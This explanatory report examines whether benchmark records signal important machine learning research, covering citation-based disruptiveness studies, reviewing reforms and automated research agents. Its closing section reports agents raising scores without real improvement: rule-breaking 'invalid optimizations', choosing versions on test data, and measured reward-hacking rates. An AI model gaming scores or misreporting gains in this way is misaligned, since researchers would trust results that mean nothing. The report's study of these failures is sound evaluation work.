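Famous cases can't show how often a record leads to something important. That would require counting all papers, including forgotten ones, by whether they set a record and whether they led to something important. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* attempts part of this with 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. It calls a submission a catalyst if the later papers that build on it measurably redirect research.

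The study's main measure gives every paper two vectors, or lists of numbers, calculated from the network of citations. One, p, summarizes the earlier work that the paper draws on, and the other, f, summarizes the later work that draws on the paper. The disruptiveness score is

Δ = 1 − (f · p) / (|f| |p|).

It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, which means that later papers continued the same line of research, and it rises as the vectors diverge. The average was 0.76.

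The study also sorts catalysts into five overlapping types:

- A topic initiator comes before rapid growth in its topic, whose average share of submissions at least doubles.
- A topic bridge comes before an increase in citations between topics that had little contact.
- A within-topic redirector comes before a shift in what papers on its topic are about.
- A simultaneous catalyst is one of several papers that made similar advances at about the same time.
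- A recognition-misaligned paper has a high Δ but received weak or sharply divided reviews.

Review scores did not predict Δ. The correlation between a paper's average score and its Δ was −0.003, and accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average Δ (0.760 and 0.762). About 10.3% of the rejected papers were among the top tenth for disruptiveness, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. The comparison included only rejected papers that had reappeared elsewhere, and these were probably better than the average rejected paper.

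The measure may be too noisy to show that reviewers cannot recognize influential work. It picked out the most cited papers fairly well in the main analysis. But when the study recalculated Δ with fewer samples and a different processing order, the new rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the original ones, between −0.10 and −0.18. If two versions of a measure disagree this much about individual papers, it is unsurprising that neither agrees with reviewers. The measure also gave low scores to some prize-winning papers, including an influential one on image generation, because the work that followed stayed close to its sources.

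The study's formula classifies a paper as a topic initiator based only on its topic and year, so every paper on a growing topic gets the same label as the one that started the growth. The study reports that topics grew 7.55 times as much after initiators as after comparison papers, but its definition of an initiator already includes fast growth.

Reviewers' judgments were weakly related to future citations. Among rejected papers that reappeared, borderline cases later had a median of about nine citations, compared with five for clear rejections. An earlier analysis of ICLR by Tran and colleagues, which the study cites, also found only a weak link between review scores and citations.

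The study doesn't test whether benchmark records predict influence, because it didn't identify which submissions had set a record. Measuring how much more often record-setting papers become influential than others would require adding that information.

### The case for small gains

Defenders of benchmarking can answer that no single record has to be important. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. People remember AlexNet's jump in 2012, but AlexNet still got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, and later methods removed more than three quarters of those errors within three years. Dropout and batch normalization, two training techniques, came into common use because they raised ImageNet scores.

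Much smaller steps can also add up. Suppose that ten papers in a row each remove 5% of the remaining errors. Together they remove

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40% of the errors. None of the ten might deserve a prize, but a user would notice the difference. If reviewers had rejected each paper because its gain was too small to be important, the user would have none of it. This is a good reason to publish small, real gains, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which paper will matter most.

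Defenders also point out that the usual alternative to a score is somebody's opinion. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 166 submissions, they reached different decisions on 25.9% of them. Research on peer review has found that reviewers favor people with high status. *Catalyst Papers* also found signs that reviewers follow fashion. ICLR reviewers rated papers on text-to-video generation and diffusion models well above their later disruptiveness, and papers on less popular subjects, such as quantum machine learning, below it. The noise in Δ is again a reason for caution, but the pattern is plausible.

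A score on a shared benchmark lets an unknown student argue for their work without relying on a famous supervisor or a popular subject. People who want reviewers to give more weight to ideas need to explain how they would keep reviewers' judgments of those ideas fair.

Two position papers from 2026 challenge this defense. Diaz-Rodriguez doubts that benchmark gains accumulate as easily as the calculation above assumes. Authors often report that a change raised the score without offering a hypothesis about why, which makes their findings hard for later researchers to reuse or contradict. Two methods that each remove 5% of errors might also remove the same errors. Researchers could test this by combining ten such published improvements in one system. A reduction in errors close to 40% would support the defenders, while a reduction of 10% would suggest that the methods mostly remove the same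 errors.

Diaz-Rodriguez also describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models and elaborate methods as signs of depth, which favors big laboratories. He wants the field's unit of value to be the idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does. The idea should predict a signature, a pattern that would appear in a real model if the idea were right, and researchers would then design an experiment to look for it.

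One of his examples is mixup, a method that trains a network on blends of two examples and their labels. This is meant to make the network behave more smoothly between the examples it has seen. If so, its output should change roughly in a straight line as one picture blends into another, and the network should memorize fewer wrong labels. Researchers can test both predictions without setting a record.

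This tests understanding better than a higher score does, but a result can be important for other reasons. Diaz-Rodriguez lists AlexNet and GPT-3 as examples of benchmark-driven engineering, and both changed what people could do before anyone could explain in detail how they worked. He accepts that benchmarks show what works. If reviewers gave credit only for explanations, they would risk rejecting papers like these.

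Lotfi and colleagues are more concerned about ideas that disappear. They borrow the biological term *exaptation*, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, jaw bones of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Machine learning similarly repurposed graphics chips and U-Net, a network designed for medical images that others later used to generate pictures. An idea has to survive until somebody finds its second use, and they argue that fewer low-scoring ideas will survive if most credit comes from benchmark scores.

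They consider the objection that benchmark culture has produced enormous successes. They reply that benchmark culture chose among ideas that researchers had kept alive through long periods of neglect, and that it may not be creating enough new ones. They also think past success is a poor guide to problems such as making AI systems safe or interpretable, where people don't agree on what counts as success. A benchmark for safety could focus the field on whichever definition of safety became popular first.

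Another objection is that nobody can observe lost ideas, so the harm from losing them can never be checked. Lotfi and colleagues admit this and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison is a reasonable argument for funding some work that has no benchmark, but it doesn't show that the losses are large. The ideas in their historical examples all survived, and neural machine translation, which they say benchmarks may have delayed, eventually won on benchmarks.

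The study by Koch and his colleagues also weakens the claim that scores protect against the influence of prestige. They counted how often researchers used datasets from each of about 400 institutions, and about 12 of them accounted for at least half of the use. A student from an unknown university can win on a test that Stanford made, but a high score won't help the student argue that it is the wrong test, and a new dataset from an unknown university may find few users.

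### When a record is good evidence

A record is evidence of importance if important papers set records more often than other papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 papers are important, and that 12 of those 20 set a record, as do 294 of the other 980.

| | Important | Not important | Share that is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 12 | 294 | 3.9% |
| No record | 8 | 686 | 1.2% |

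In this example a record more than triples the chance that a paper is important, yet 96% of the papers with records are not. A conference that accepted only papers with records would also reject eight of the 20 important ones. The real numbers are unknown, but important papers are rare by most definitions, so even a useful signal will produce many false alarms.

A benchmark gain should be the strongest evidence of an important result when the test is close to the job, as in transcribing speech or predicting the shapes of proteins, because a higher score then needs little interpretation. A large gain is better evidence than a small one, especially if it makes a method accurate enough to rely on. A gain is also more important if others can afford to run the method, and if the paper shows which change produced the gain, so that researchers can use that change elsewhere.

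A gain of 0.3 points on a suite meant to measure general language understanding is much weaker evidence. If it came from a larger version of an existing model, other researchers may learn only that size helped again. The paper may still deserve publication as one of many small steps. The lack of a record is even weaker evidence about the value of work meant to explain a method, make it cheaper or open up a new problem, because the benchmark wasn't designed to measure those things.

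## Have changes to reviewing and publishing reduced the reward for records?

Several venues now tell reviewers that a paper doesn't need to set a record, or accept kinds of work to which records don't apply. It is much harder to establish whether authors gain less from records as a result.

Most reforms try to raise the chances of publication for papers without records. Others try to make unsupported record claims less rewarding. In the earlier example of an author choosing between projects, a paper had a 45% chance of publication with a record and 20% without one, which made the small, safe project 17.5 percentage points more likely to be published than the unfamiliar idea. If reviewers accepted 35% of the papers without a record and nothing else changed, the difference would shrink to 7 points.

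### What conferences tell reviewers

The most detailed instructions come from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by ACL and its sister conferences. It gives reviewers a list of 16 common objections that often aren't real weaknesses. One is that a paper's results don't surpass the state of the art. Under the guidelines, surpassing it is "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". An engineering paper might offer better efficiency or interpretability instead, and if its authors don't claim a record, reviewers shouldn't hold the lack of one against them.

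The same list covers complaints that a method is too simple, that results are negative, or that authors should have compared their method with a company's closed model. Reviewers may ask for that comparison only if it bears directly on the authors' claims, partly because a closed model may have been trained on the test questions.

Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviews that break these rules. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, judges the complaint and considers it when summarizing the reviews. Reviewers must also explain in writing any low score for soundness. But they give a separate score for "excitement", which reflects personal taste and needs no explanation, so a reviewer who finds papers without records dull can still give them a low score.

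ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results isn't enough on its own to reject a paper. It also didn't require authors to compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline, or with papers that had appeared only as preprints.

Reviewers can still have a good reason to hold a losing score against a paper. In ICLR's example of a good negative review, the reviewer points out that an older method did better than the new one at the video game Pong. The reviewer suspects that the older method lost on the other tests only because the authors hadn't tuned it properly.

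NeurIPS is less direct in its 2026 instructions. Only the guidance for theory papers says that a new algorithm need not outperform the state of the art. In the general guidance, NeurIPS asks, among other things, whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, but it gives equal value to insights from evaluating existing methods and to gains in efficiency or fairness. ICML doesn't mention the state of the art in the instructions for its main review form. It asks reviewers to consider whether even a modest improvement could open new directions or be of practical use.

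A conference can issue instructions like these with almost no effort. But a reviewer who can't reject a paper for failing to set a record has to judge its contribution some other way, and the instructions don't provide the time or expertise to do that.

### A journal that asks about claims

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, changes the grounds for acceptance. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require convincing evidence for a paper's claims and findings that interest some of the journal's readers. If the claims go beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or claim less.

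The group in the invented example could therefore claim that its method reads street signs more accurately than the old one and is about equally good on birds. That claim would still be true if a rival had posted 94.5 on Signs a week earlier. The group would have to persuade reviewers that somebody wants to know it, which is much easier than persuading them that the method is the best in the world.

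Checking claims this way takes work. TMLR's median turnaround for conference-length papers was 97 days in 2024, according to its annual report, six days longer than the year before. The process would take 60 to 70 days if everyone met their deadlines, but editors often had trouble finding responsive reviewers. TMLR was still faster than NeurIPS, which took 126 days that year.

The main objection is that a hiring committee learns less from an acceptance by TMLR. In 2024 the journal accepted 69% of the papers that went through full review, or 51% counting those that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. ICLR accepts about a third. If a committee treats publication as a sign of importance, authors will get less credit for publishing in a journal with a deliberately lower bar for importance, however carefully it checks their work.

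TMLR has partly addressed this. In October 2025 the journal joined a scheme through which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR feature journal papers at their meetings. It also gives an annual award for outstanding work. A paper can therefore be accepted without setting a benchmark record and later gain some of the credit that a conference paper brings.

### Separate tracks and limits on submissions

NeurIPS has a separate track for work on how the field tests its methods, called Datasets and Benchmarks in 2025 and Evaluations and Datasets in 2026. NeurIPS tells reviewers of new benchmarks and of studies of existing ones that "Beating a baseline is not required." The track also takes replications, audits of earlier evaluations and well-supported negative findings.

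In return for this freedom, anyone contributing a dataset must supply a machine-readable description of it, including its limits and known biases, and reviewers must be able to get the data without asking the authors. A paper that offers an evaluation tool without releasing the code faces rejection unless the authors have a convincing reason.

The track gives researchers a way to earn credit for finding faults in benchmarks, but it doesn't help main-track papers whose new methods fall short of the record. It may also increase the number of records, since researchers can set them on each successful new benchmark. NeurIPS requires authors to explain which claims a new dataset can support, which could at least make those records easier to interpret. Similarly, its guidelines for competition proposals state that competitions should produce scientific insight and "not just a leaderboard".

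Position papers, which argue for a view about the field, also have their own review process at ICML. The title must state the position, and a compulsory section must answer credible opposing views. Reviewers judge how well the authors support their position and are told not to comment on whether they agree. This process gives the conference more reviewing to do, and an obvious objection is that authors can earn credit for complaining about a problem without solving it. Still, Oh's criticism of record claims appeared at ICML as a position paper, so researchers can now publish at a major conference by criticizing how the field gives credit.

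ICLR will allow each author at most 20 submissions to its 2027 meeting, of which only one may have no author qualified to review. It hopes that authors will send fewer, more complete papers. The upper limit will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The limit of one could matter more to newcomers, but an author who has one submission and needs a publication would still choose a safer project over an unfamiliar idea.

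### Publishing methods that don't win

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, propose publishing more papers whose methods fail to beat the state of the art. They think predictive performance has become an easily measured stand-in for a paper's worth, and that researchers abandon work that falls short because they expect reviewers to reject it. Other groups then spend time and computing power on the same failed ideas.

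They define a negative result as a failure to show that a method performs significantly better than existing ones on relevant problems. This covers new methods that don't beat existing ones and established methods that do worse than expected. The second kind is easier to publish and can be influential. In 1994, for example, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues analyzed why recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were so hard to train. Their paper, which became famous, showed that the signal used to adjust the network tended to vanish over long sequences.

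A new method's failure is harder to interpret because the method may have a bug, or its authors may have stopped tuning it too soon. Whether a method counts as a failure also depends on the size of the test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a method that is really better could easily fail to show a statistically significant advantage. Reviewers would need as much evidence that a failed method got a fair chance as they should demand for the baselines in a paper that claims a record.

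NeurIPS has adopted a demanding version of the idea. In 2026 authors can label a main-track submission "Negative Results", but it must contradict a widely held belief and explain the failure. This label would suit a paper like Bengio's better than the many ordinary failures that Karl and colleagues also want published. Workshops have been more open to negative results. One called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" ran at NeurIPS for several years.

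Authors may also have reasons not to publish failures. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers prefer to publish negative results only if competition isn't too fierce. In a race for a benchmark record, a group that reveals a failed approach saves its rivals several weeks of work.

### Correcting records that don't hold up

A record can earn credit for years after somebody finds a fault in it. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 paper on an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Its authors reported an improvement over a widely used optimizer, but another researcher found that they had tuned the older one badly. That researcher posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, explaining that the research community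 would not value one.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review critiques of published work in a dedicated track, with the original authors taking part. They argue that the largest conferences have no good way to correct a paper after accepting it. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. A blog post can spread faster, but experts may never check it, and its influence depends partly on how many followers the critic has.

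Critics would have more reason to re-tune neglected baselines if they could publish the results as a conference paper, and authors would then have more reason to tune those baselines properly themselves. The track could therefore reduce the expected reward for a weak record even if it published few papers.

It would also need expert reviewers, whom Schaeffer and colleagues themselves describe as scarce. Judging a critique can take longer than judging an ordinary paper, because the reviewer has to understand two sets of experiments. A reward for refutations could encourage people to target famous papers or exaggerate small mistakes. The original authors could point out exaggerations, but they have an interest in defending their paper.

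The case for a separate track relies heavily on anecdotes, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They mention a critique in the online journal *Distill* that received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized, and blame the difference on the low visibility of such venues. But researchers who use a method normally cite the paper that introduced it, so a critique might receive far fewer citations wherever it appeared.

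Parts of the proposal already exist. ACL Rolling Review counts failed reproductions as valid contributions, and the NeurIPS evaluation track accepts audits of earlier tests. A critic who found that a record depended on a badly tuned baseline could submit to either if the topic fit. But neither is a dedicated forum for refutations, and the NeurIPS main track has no category for them in 2026.

### Making the claim fit the result

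Oh proposes an easier change. When their lead is narrow or inconsistent, authors would write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state of the art" and report the share of datasets on which they won. Conferences would address these claims in their reviewer guidelines and submission checklists, and leaderboards would show how uncertain each ranking is. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's preferences between pairs of answers, already publishes uncertainty ranges.

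None of this requires a new experiment. Oh takes medicine as the model, where journals ask researchers for a checklist of how they ran a clinical trial so that readers can judge whether to trust the result. But authors may fill in a checklist without thinking. Some have answered "yes" to every question on ACL Rolling Review's research checklist, even questions that didn't apply, and since December 2024 ACL Rolling Review may reject such papers without review.

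New wording may not change what readers infer either. Oh admits that "ranks first" could come to suggest the same broad superiority that "state of the art" does now.

Oh also writes that venues don't penalize claims that go beyond the evidence. This is too strong as a description of written policy. TMLR's most important test is whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, and ICLR asks reviewers the same question. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to look for exaggerated claims, badly tuned baselines, and reports of the best score from an unknown number of attempts. Oh may still be right about what happens in practice, since a busy reviewer can miss all of these problems.

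### Why one careful author can't change the custom

Suppose two groups submit equally good papers, and each can either describe its result modestly or claim the state of the art on weak evidence. The table shows the first group's chance of acceptance in each case, using invented numbers.

| | Rival is modest | Rival claims the state of the art |
|---|---|---|
| **Group is modest** | 30% | 20% |
| **Group claims the state of the art** | 40% | 30% |

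The group gains 10 percentage points by making the claim, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both make the claim and both end up at 30%, the same as if neither had. A group that is honest on its own drops to 20%. Readers are worse off because they can no longer tell a solid record from a doubtful one.

This is why Oh wants conferences to act rather than relying on authors' consciences. A conference can change the chances for everybody at once, but it would have to be fairly strict. If reviewers caught one unsupported claim in four and rejected every paper they caught, claiming the record would still give the group a 30% chance against a modest rival and 22.5% against a boastful one. Without the claim, its chances would be no better against the modest rival and worse against the boastful one.

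The problem is only as serious as the advantage authors gain from the claim, and Oh doesn't measure that advantage. Reviewers who read the results table may ignore the adjective used to describe the results. They may even mark down authors who promise too much, in which case honest authors would already have an advantage.

### What the change in abstracts can tell us

Between 2021 and 2025, mentions of the state of the art became rarer in ACL abstracts but slightly more common in NeurIPS abstracts. The timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that ACL's stronger instructions caused the difference.

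In 2021, the first year of Oh's count, ACL was already telling reviewers not to reject papers for falling short of the state of the art. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* from that year explains that some reviewers at earlier conferences had put too much emphasis on it. More than half of the later fall in the share came between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. Authors could not report bad reviews until after the 2024 conference, and the share fell by less than one point in the following year.

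The research itself also changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when many language researchers turned to testing and analyzing models that companies had built. A paper about why such a model makes mistakes has no benchmark record to report. NeurIPS, however, covers many subjects in which academics can still compete with companies for the best score.

The instructions may have helped. The share also fell at ICLR, which has an explicit rule, and rose slightly at ICML, whose main review form has none. This is consistent with such rules working, but four conferences that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm it.

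Counting abstracts also measures how authors describe their work, not what reviewers reward. Authors could stop writing "state of the art" and still depend on record results for acceptance. A conference could test whether ICLR's rule affects ratings by showing it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how the two halves rate papers that fall just short of a record. NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models, so experiments on reviewing are practical.

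### Would taste and prestige replace the score?

Defenders of benchmarks worry that reviewers who can't rely on scores will favor fashionable topics and famous laboratories. ICLR's organizers give this worry some support in explaining the 2027 limits. They call a paper's correctness "mostly objective" but its significance "entirely subjective", and say that shared taste defines research communities. ACL Rolling Review warns its reviewers that they may unknowingly favor well-known laboratories.

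The worry is strongest if reviewers start judging papers by whether they are exciting instead of whether they set a record. An unknown student can point to a good score, but may have no way to persuade a reviewer who finds the topic dull. Double-blind reviewing offers some protection, although a reviewer who has seen the preprint may know who wrote the paper.

But taste already has a large influence on decisions. In Kargaran and colleagues' analysis of ICLR reviews, complaints about novelty and contribution predicted scores better than complaints about experiments did. If a reviewer also demands a record, an unknown student may have to satisfy the reviewer's taste and beat results from companies with far larger budgets, such as Google.

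Reviewers can still use benchmark scores under all of these reforms. Under TMLR's rules, a student who claims a more accurate method still needs a fair comparison to prove it, and can use that comparison to answer a skeptical reviewer. Because TMLR reviewers have to judge only whether some readers would be interested, their own taste should matter less than at a conference that tries to pick the most significant third of its submissions.

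Readers then decide what deserves attention according to their own tastes, and they can usually see who wrote each paper. If they rely on recommendations from people they trust, as most of the researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues did when choosing models, the student may publish the paper and still struggle to find readers.

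## What do automated research systems produce when a benchmark score is their goal?

Software can now carry out the routine of slightly changing the leading method, running the benchmark and keeping whatever scores higher. An automated research system is an AI system that proposes, codes and runs experiments with little human help, and some also write papers. It normally relies on one or more agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and decide what to do next based on the results.

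When the goal is a benchmark score, automated research systems can improve many published methods, mostly by small amounts and with familiar techniques. They do much worse on research questions that have no single score to raise.

### The improvement loop

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight agents that takes a published machine learning paper and tries to beat its main result.

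1. Find the paper's code, data and any trained models it needs, and choose the one score to improve.
2. Get the code running, fill in missing pieces, and measure the score that the original method reaches on the system's own computers.
3. List at least ten possible changes, from a new setting to a new algorithm, and strike out any that would make the comparison unfair.
4. Save the code, make one change, and run the paper's evaluation.
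5. Keep the change if the score is the best so far, and otherwise usually go back to the saved code. Then choose the next change.

A loop like this can easily spend all its time adjusting settings. If AutoSOTA has changed only parameters for three rounds in a row, the next change must alter the method more deeply. The system then gives that change up to five more rounds to improve the results before undoing it.

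To test AutoSOTA, Li and colleagues collected recent papers from eight leading conferences and kept those that introduced a method and came with usable code. That left 2,347 candidates, of which they tried 745. They dropped papers whose software they couldn't install and papers whose experiment needed more than four GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor). AutoSOTA improved 105 of the remaining 125, taking about five hours on each.

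### How large were the gains?

AutoSOTA succeeded on 84% of the papers that passed this screening, or 14% of the 745 that Li and colleagues tried. The 84% applies to papers with working code and experiments that need little computing power. The 14% may be too low for papers with public code in general, since AutoSOTA might have improved some of the more demanding ones with more computing power.

Li and colleagues sorted the gains into 64 that changed the algorithm, with a mean improvement of 8.82%, and 41 that only tuned parameters, with a mean of 5.67%. Together these give an overall mean of

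(64 × 8.82 + 41 × 5.67) / 105 ≈ 7.6%,

although their introduction claims "nearly 10%". A few large gains pull even the lower figure up. The median in their list of results is about 2.7%, and 23 of the 105 gains are below 1%. Five papers contribute more than a quarter of the total.

The list gives a percentage for each paper without naming the metric, so it mixes gains in speed, accuracy, correlation and error, which makes the averages hard to interpret. One of the largest gains, 51.4%, came from a program that plans delivery routes. Its score was the optimality gap, which is how much longer its routes are than the best possible ones. AutoSOTA cut that gap from 0.914% to 0.444%, which made the routes only about 0.5% shorter, and the running time rose from about 3.7 seconds to 103. A delivery company might accept that for a plan it makes once a day, but not for one it revises every minute.

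Li and colleagues call the 105 results "new SOTA models", but they compared each one only with the method in the original paper. Some may not be records in the usual sense, because another group could have published a higher score since then.

The AutoSOTA paper describes the 20 papers without a successful result (16% of the total) in two incompatible ways. In its category definitions, these are cases in which AutoSOTA found nothing better than the original method. In its discussion of the results, the same 20 are "invalid optimizations", in which the system may have broken its rules and the agent that enforces them failed to prevent it. If the second description is correct, only a later audit caught these invalid gains, and trust in the other 105 results depends on how reliable that audit was.

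### Did anyone check the gains on new data?

Careful researchers choose between versions of a method using separate data, called the validation set, and save the test set for a final measurement. Otherwise a version may win only because it happens to suit the test examples.

AutoSOTA runs the original paper's evaluation after each change and keeps the version with the best score. At the end, it repeats that evaluation on the winning version. This could expose a broken program, but not a version that happens to suit the test data. Li and colleagues describe no check on data held out from the search. Their rules forbid training or calibrating a method on test data, but the test data can still shape the method if the system uses test scores to choose which version to keep.

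This happened in Li and colleagues' case study of a model that predicts the S&P 500 stock index. AutoSOTA guided its search by the model's average error on the test set, which fell from 17.127 to 14.096, or by 17.7%. Li and colleagues report 19.0% because they measured from the original paper's 17.411, even though AutoSOTA had already obtained 17.127 with the unmodified code.

The best of many attempts also benefits from luck, as the best of 20 equal methods did in the earlier calculation. Luck and a good fit to the test set are unlikely to explain the largest gains, but they could explain many below 1%. The list of results gives one number per paper, with no range from repeated runs, so readers can't tell which small gains are real.

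### A faster program and a higher correlation

Two of AutoSOTA's case studies show that a higher score can matter in very different ways. The first is FR-Spec, a method that speeds up text generation in language models using speculative decoding. A fast program drafts the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) and the full model checks them together, which saves time when it accepts the draft.

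AutoSOTA found that the full model was rejecting too many drafts because a line of code reused the wrong token numbers after each check, which corrupted the next step. Removing that line gave the largest part of a 13.4% speedup, from 674.58 to 765.27 tokens a second. AutoSOTA also cut some unnecessary waiting between processors and adjusted a setting.

Anyone who uses this code can benefit from the correction, and the main cause of the gain is known. The correction also shows that a bug had lowered the original method's published score, so the method was better than it appeared. The fix is useful engineering, but it adds no new idea about how to generate text.

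The second paper compares moral values in Western English-speaking societies with those in language models. Its method spreads moral ratings from word to word through a network of words that people associate with one another. AutoSOTA's target was one correlation, for the moral value of care. It raised this from 0.4577 to 0.4970 by reducing the influence of very common word pairs and spreading the ratings in six stages, each with its own strength.

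This paper uses the correlation as a means of comparing people with language models, and the comparison is its main finding. A higher correlation could make the comparison more reliable, but somebody would have to repeat it with the new settings to see whether the conclusions changed. The case study ends with the higher correlation and doesn't repeat the comparison. The six strengths, from 0.84 down to 0.25, may also suit this network and this moral value better than any others.

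AutoSOTA treated the two tasks alike because each had a score to raise. The 8.6% gain on the second task is above the average for all 105 papers, so ranking the results by size would place it among the better ones.

### Rules against worthless gains

An automated system can also raise a score without improving the method at all. Li and colleagues write that this happened more often than they had expected in early trials. They responded with seven rules, which fall into a few kinds:

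- The system must leave the metric and the scoring code alone.
- Predictions must come from the model.
- The data and its division into training and test sets must stay as they were.
- The main score must not rise at a serious cost to the paper's other scores.
- Any further conditions that make a particular paper's results comparable also apply.

AutoSOTA checks its proposed changes against these rules before trying any of them, and checks any new ones it generates later. These checks also rely on language models, so they can fail. If the second description of the 20 unsuccessful papers is right, the checks failed on about one paper in six.

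Scoring agents on data they cannot see may help. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let a research system rewrite the code of an agent made by their company, Weco AI. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored higher on the hidden data.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. Each agent tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then used the faster programs in training three neural networks to see how much of the speed-up remained. In 55% of 38 cases, they counted the original agent's gain as reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.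 The rate was 32% for the final agent and 39% for one that the company's engineers had spent two years developing.

The rate of reward hacking fell even though the selection process didn't measure it, which is encouraging. But the result comes from one run and 38 cases, and the researchers couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible. Srikanth and colleagues also found that one of the new safeguards, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, had never changed which solution the agent chose.

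The final agent from the same run included a small repair that AutoSOTA's rules would probably forbid. It addressed a problem on one task, where a single failed test crashed the scoring program and erased the results of all the other tests. A ban on changing the scoring code is easy to enforce, but it also blocks honest corrections like this one.

### When the published method is hidden

AutoSOTA starts with a successful method and its authors' code. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a harder task by withholding the method. It draws on 90 papers from Nature's family of journals, in fields such as protein biology and physics, and provides agents with the data and a description of the problem. Each agent had four hours, at most one graphics processor, and no web search.

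For each task, the benchmark compares the agent's score *m* with the published one *s*:

g = (m − s) / |s|,

with the sign reversed if a lower score is better. An agent matches the published result if g is at least 0, and clearly beats it if g is above 0.1. The best of 12 agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks and at least matched it on 47.8%.

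AutoSOTA's 84% is much higher than the *NatureBench* figure in large part because it counts any improvement, however small. AutoSOTA improved results by more than 10% on only 26 of its 125 papers, or about 21%. The AutoSOTA and *NatureBench* percentages still aren't directly comparable, since AutoSOTA had the original code and *NatureBench* agents had to devise a method themselves.

The benchmark's makers also studied how ten of the agents succeeded. In 45.5% of the successful runs, the agent turned the scientific problem into an ordinary prediction task, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Tuning, engineering and larger or pretrained models accounted for most of the rest. Only 8.3% of the successes came from an alternative method based on scientific reasoning, and another 9% from an approach close to the original paper's. A biologist may be happy with a standard model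 that predicts better, but can't expect to learn much biology from it.

Some of these gains are also narrower than they look. *NatureBench* ranks agents on one main measure per dataset, but the original researchers may have designed their method to do well on several. An agent can then beat the published number without doing well on the other measures.

An agent's failure doesn't necessarily show that it lacked ideas, because the four-hour time limit was tight. In a separate test, the benchmark's makers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce the methods in them. It came within 5% of the published score, or exceeded it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, the same model matched or beat the published score on 33. The published methods were evidently hard to run in that time, even for an agent that had the papers.

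*NatureBench* shares AutoSOTA's main weakness, because agents could submit many solutions and see the exact test score each time. Another language model checked for invalid solutions afterwards and rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's 90, but none from the two Claude Opus agents. The checker was also a Claude model, so readers might reasonably want a second judge. Each agent tried each task only once, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. Two agents tied for second place at 15.6%, only two tasks behind the leader. All 12 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models may do better.

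### When the test score is hidden

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has the repeated runs and separate test data that the other two studies lack. The researchers gave six research agents 18 machine learning tasks, each with a working baseline to improve. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, could run up to 100 experiments per attempt, and saw only validation scores. After each attempt, the researchers took the version with the best validation score and measured it once on a hidden test set. They repeated everything three times.

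Improvement is expressed as a share of the range between the worst and best possible scores, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% counts as 0.10. The table gives the two leading agents' averages on five of the tasks, each followed by the spread across the three attempts.

| Task | The AI Scientist v2 | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (ContLearn.) | 0.349 ± 0.339 | 0.375 ± 0.230 |
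| Generalization (DomainBed-CM) | 0.245 ± 0.182 | 0.067 ± 0.053 |
| Causality (CausalML) | 0.040 ± 0.068 | 0.007 ± 0.012 |
| Robustness (ART) | 0.395 ± 0.026 | 0.448 ± 0.032 |
| Privacy (PrivacyMeter) | 0.482 ± 0.068 | 0.575 ± 0.025 |
| **Average of all 18 tasks** | **0.193** | **0.192** |

For The AI Scientist v2, the spread between attempts on the first task is almost as large as the average gain, so a single run could show a large gain or almost none. On the last two tasks, the gains are large and steady, so a single run would have been representative. The overall averages also depend on a few successes. For The AI Scientist v2, the gain was below 0.07 on half of the 18 tasks. Zou and colleagues count a result below the baseline as 0, so the averages leave out any harm a change did.

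The separate test set helps show how reliable the scores that agents see during a search are. For the chosen version, the validation and test improvements differed by an average of 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, or 13% to 30% of the agents' average test improvement. These are absolute differences, so some methods may have done better on the test than in the search. If AutoSOTA's gains are off by similar proportions, most of the large ones would remain. But AutoSOTA used the test score itself to choose between versions, so its results could be further off.

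Extra sophistication brought little benefit. Autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score rises. The AI Scientist v2 explores several branches of ideas and keeps a journal of what it has learned, but it did only 0.001 better than Autoresearch on average. The number of distinct solutions tried also had almost no correlation with the final improvement (0.012).

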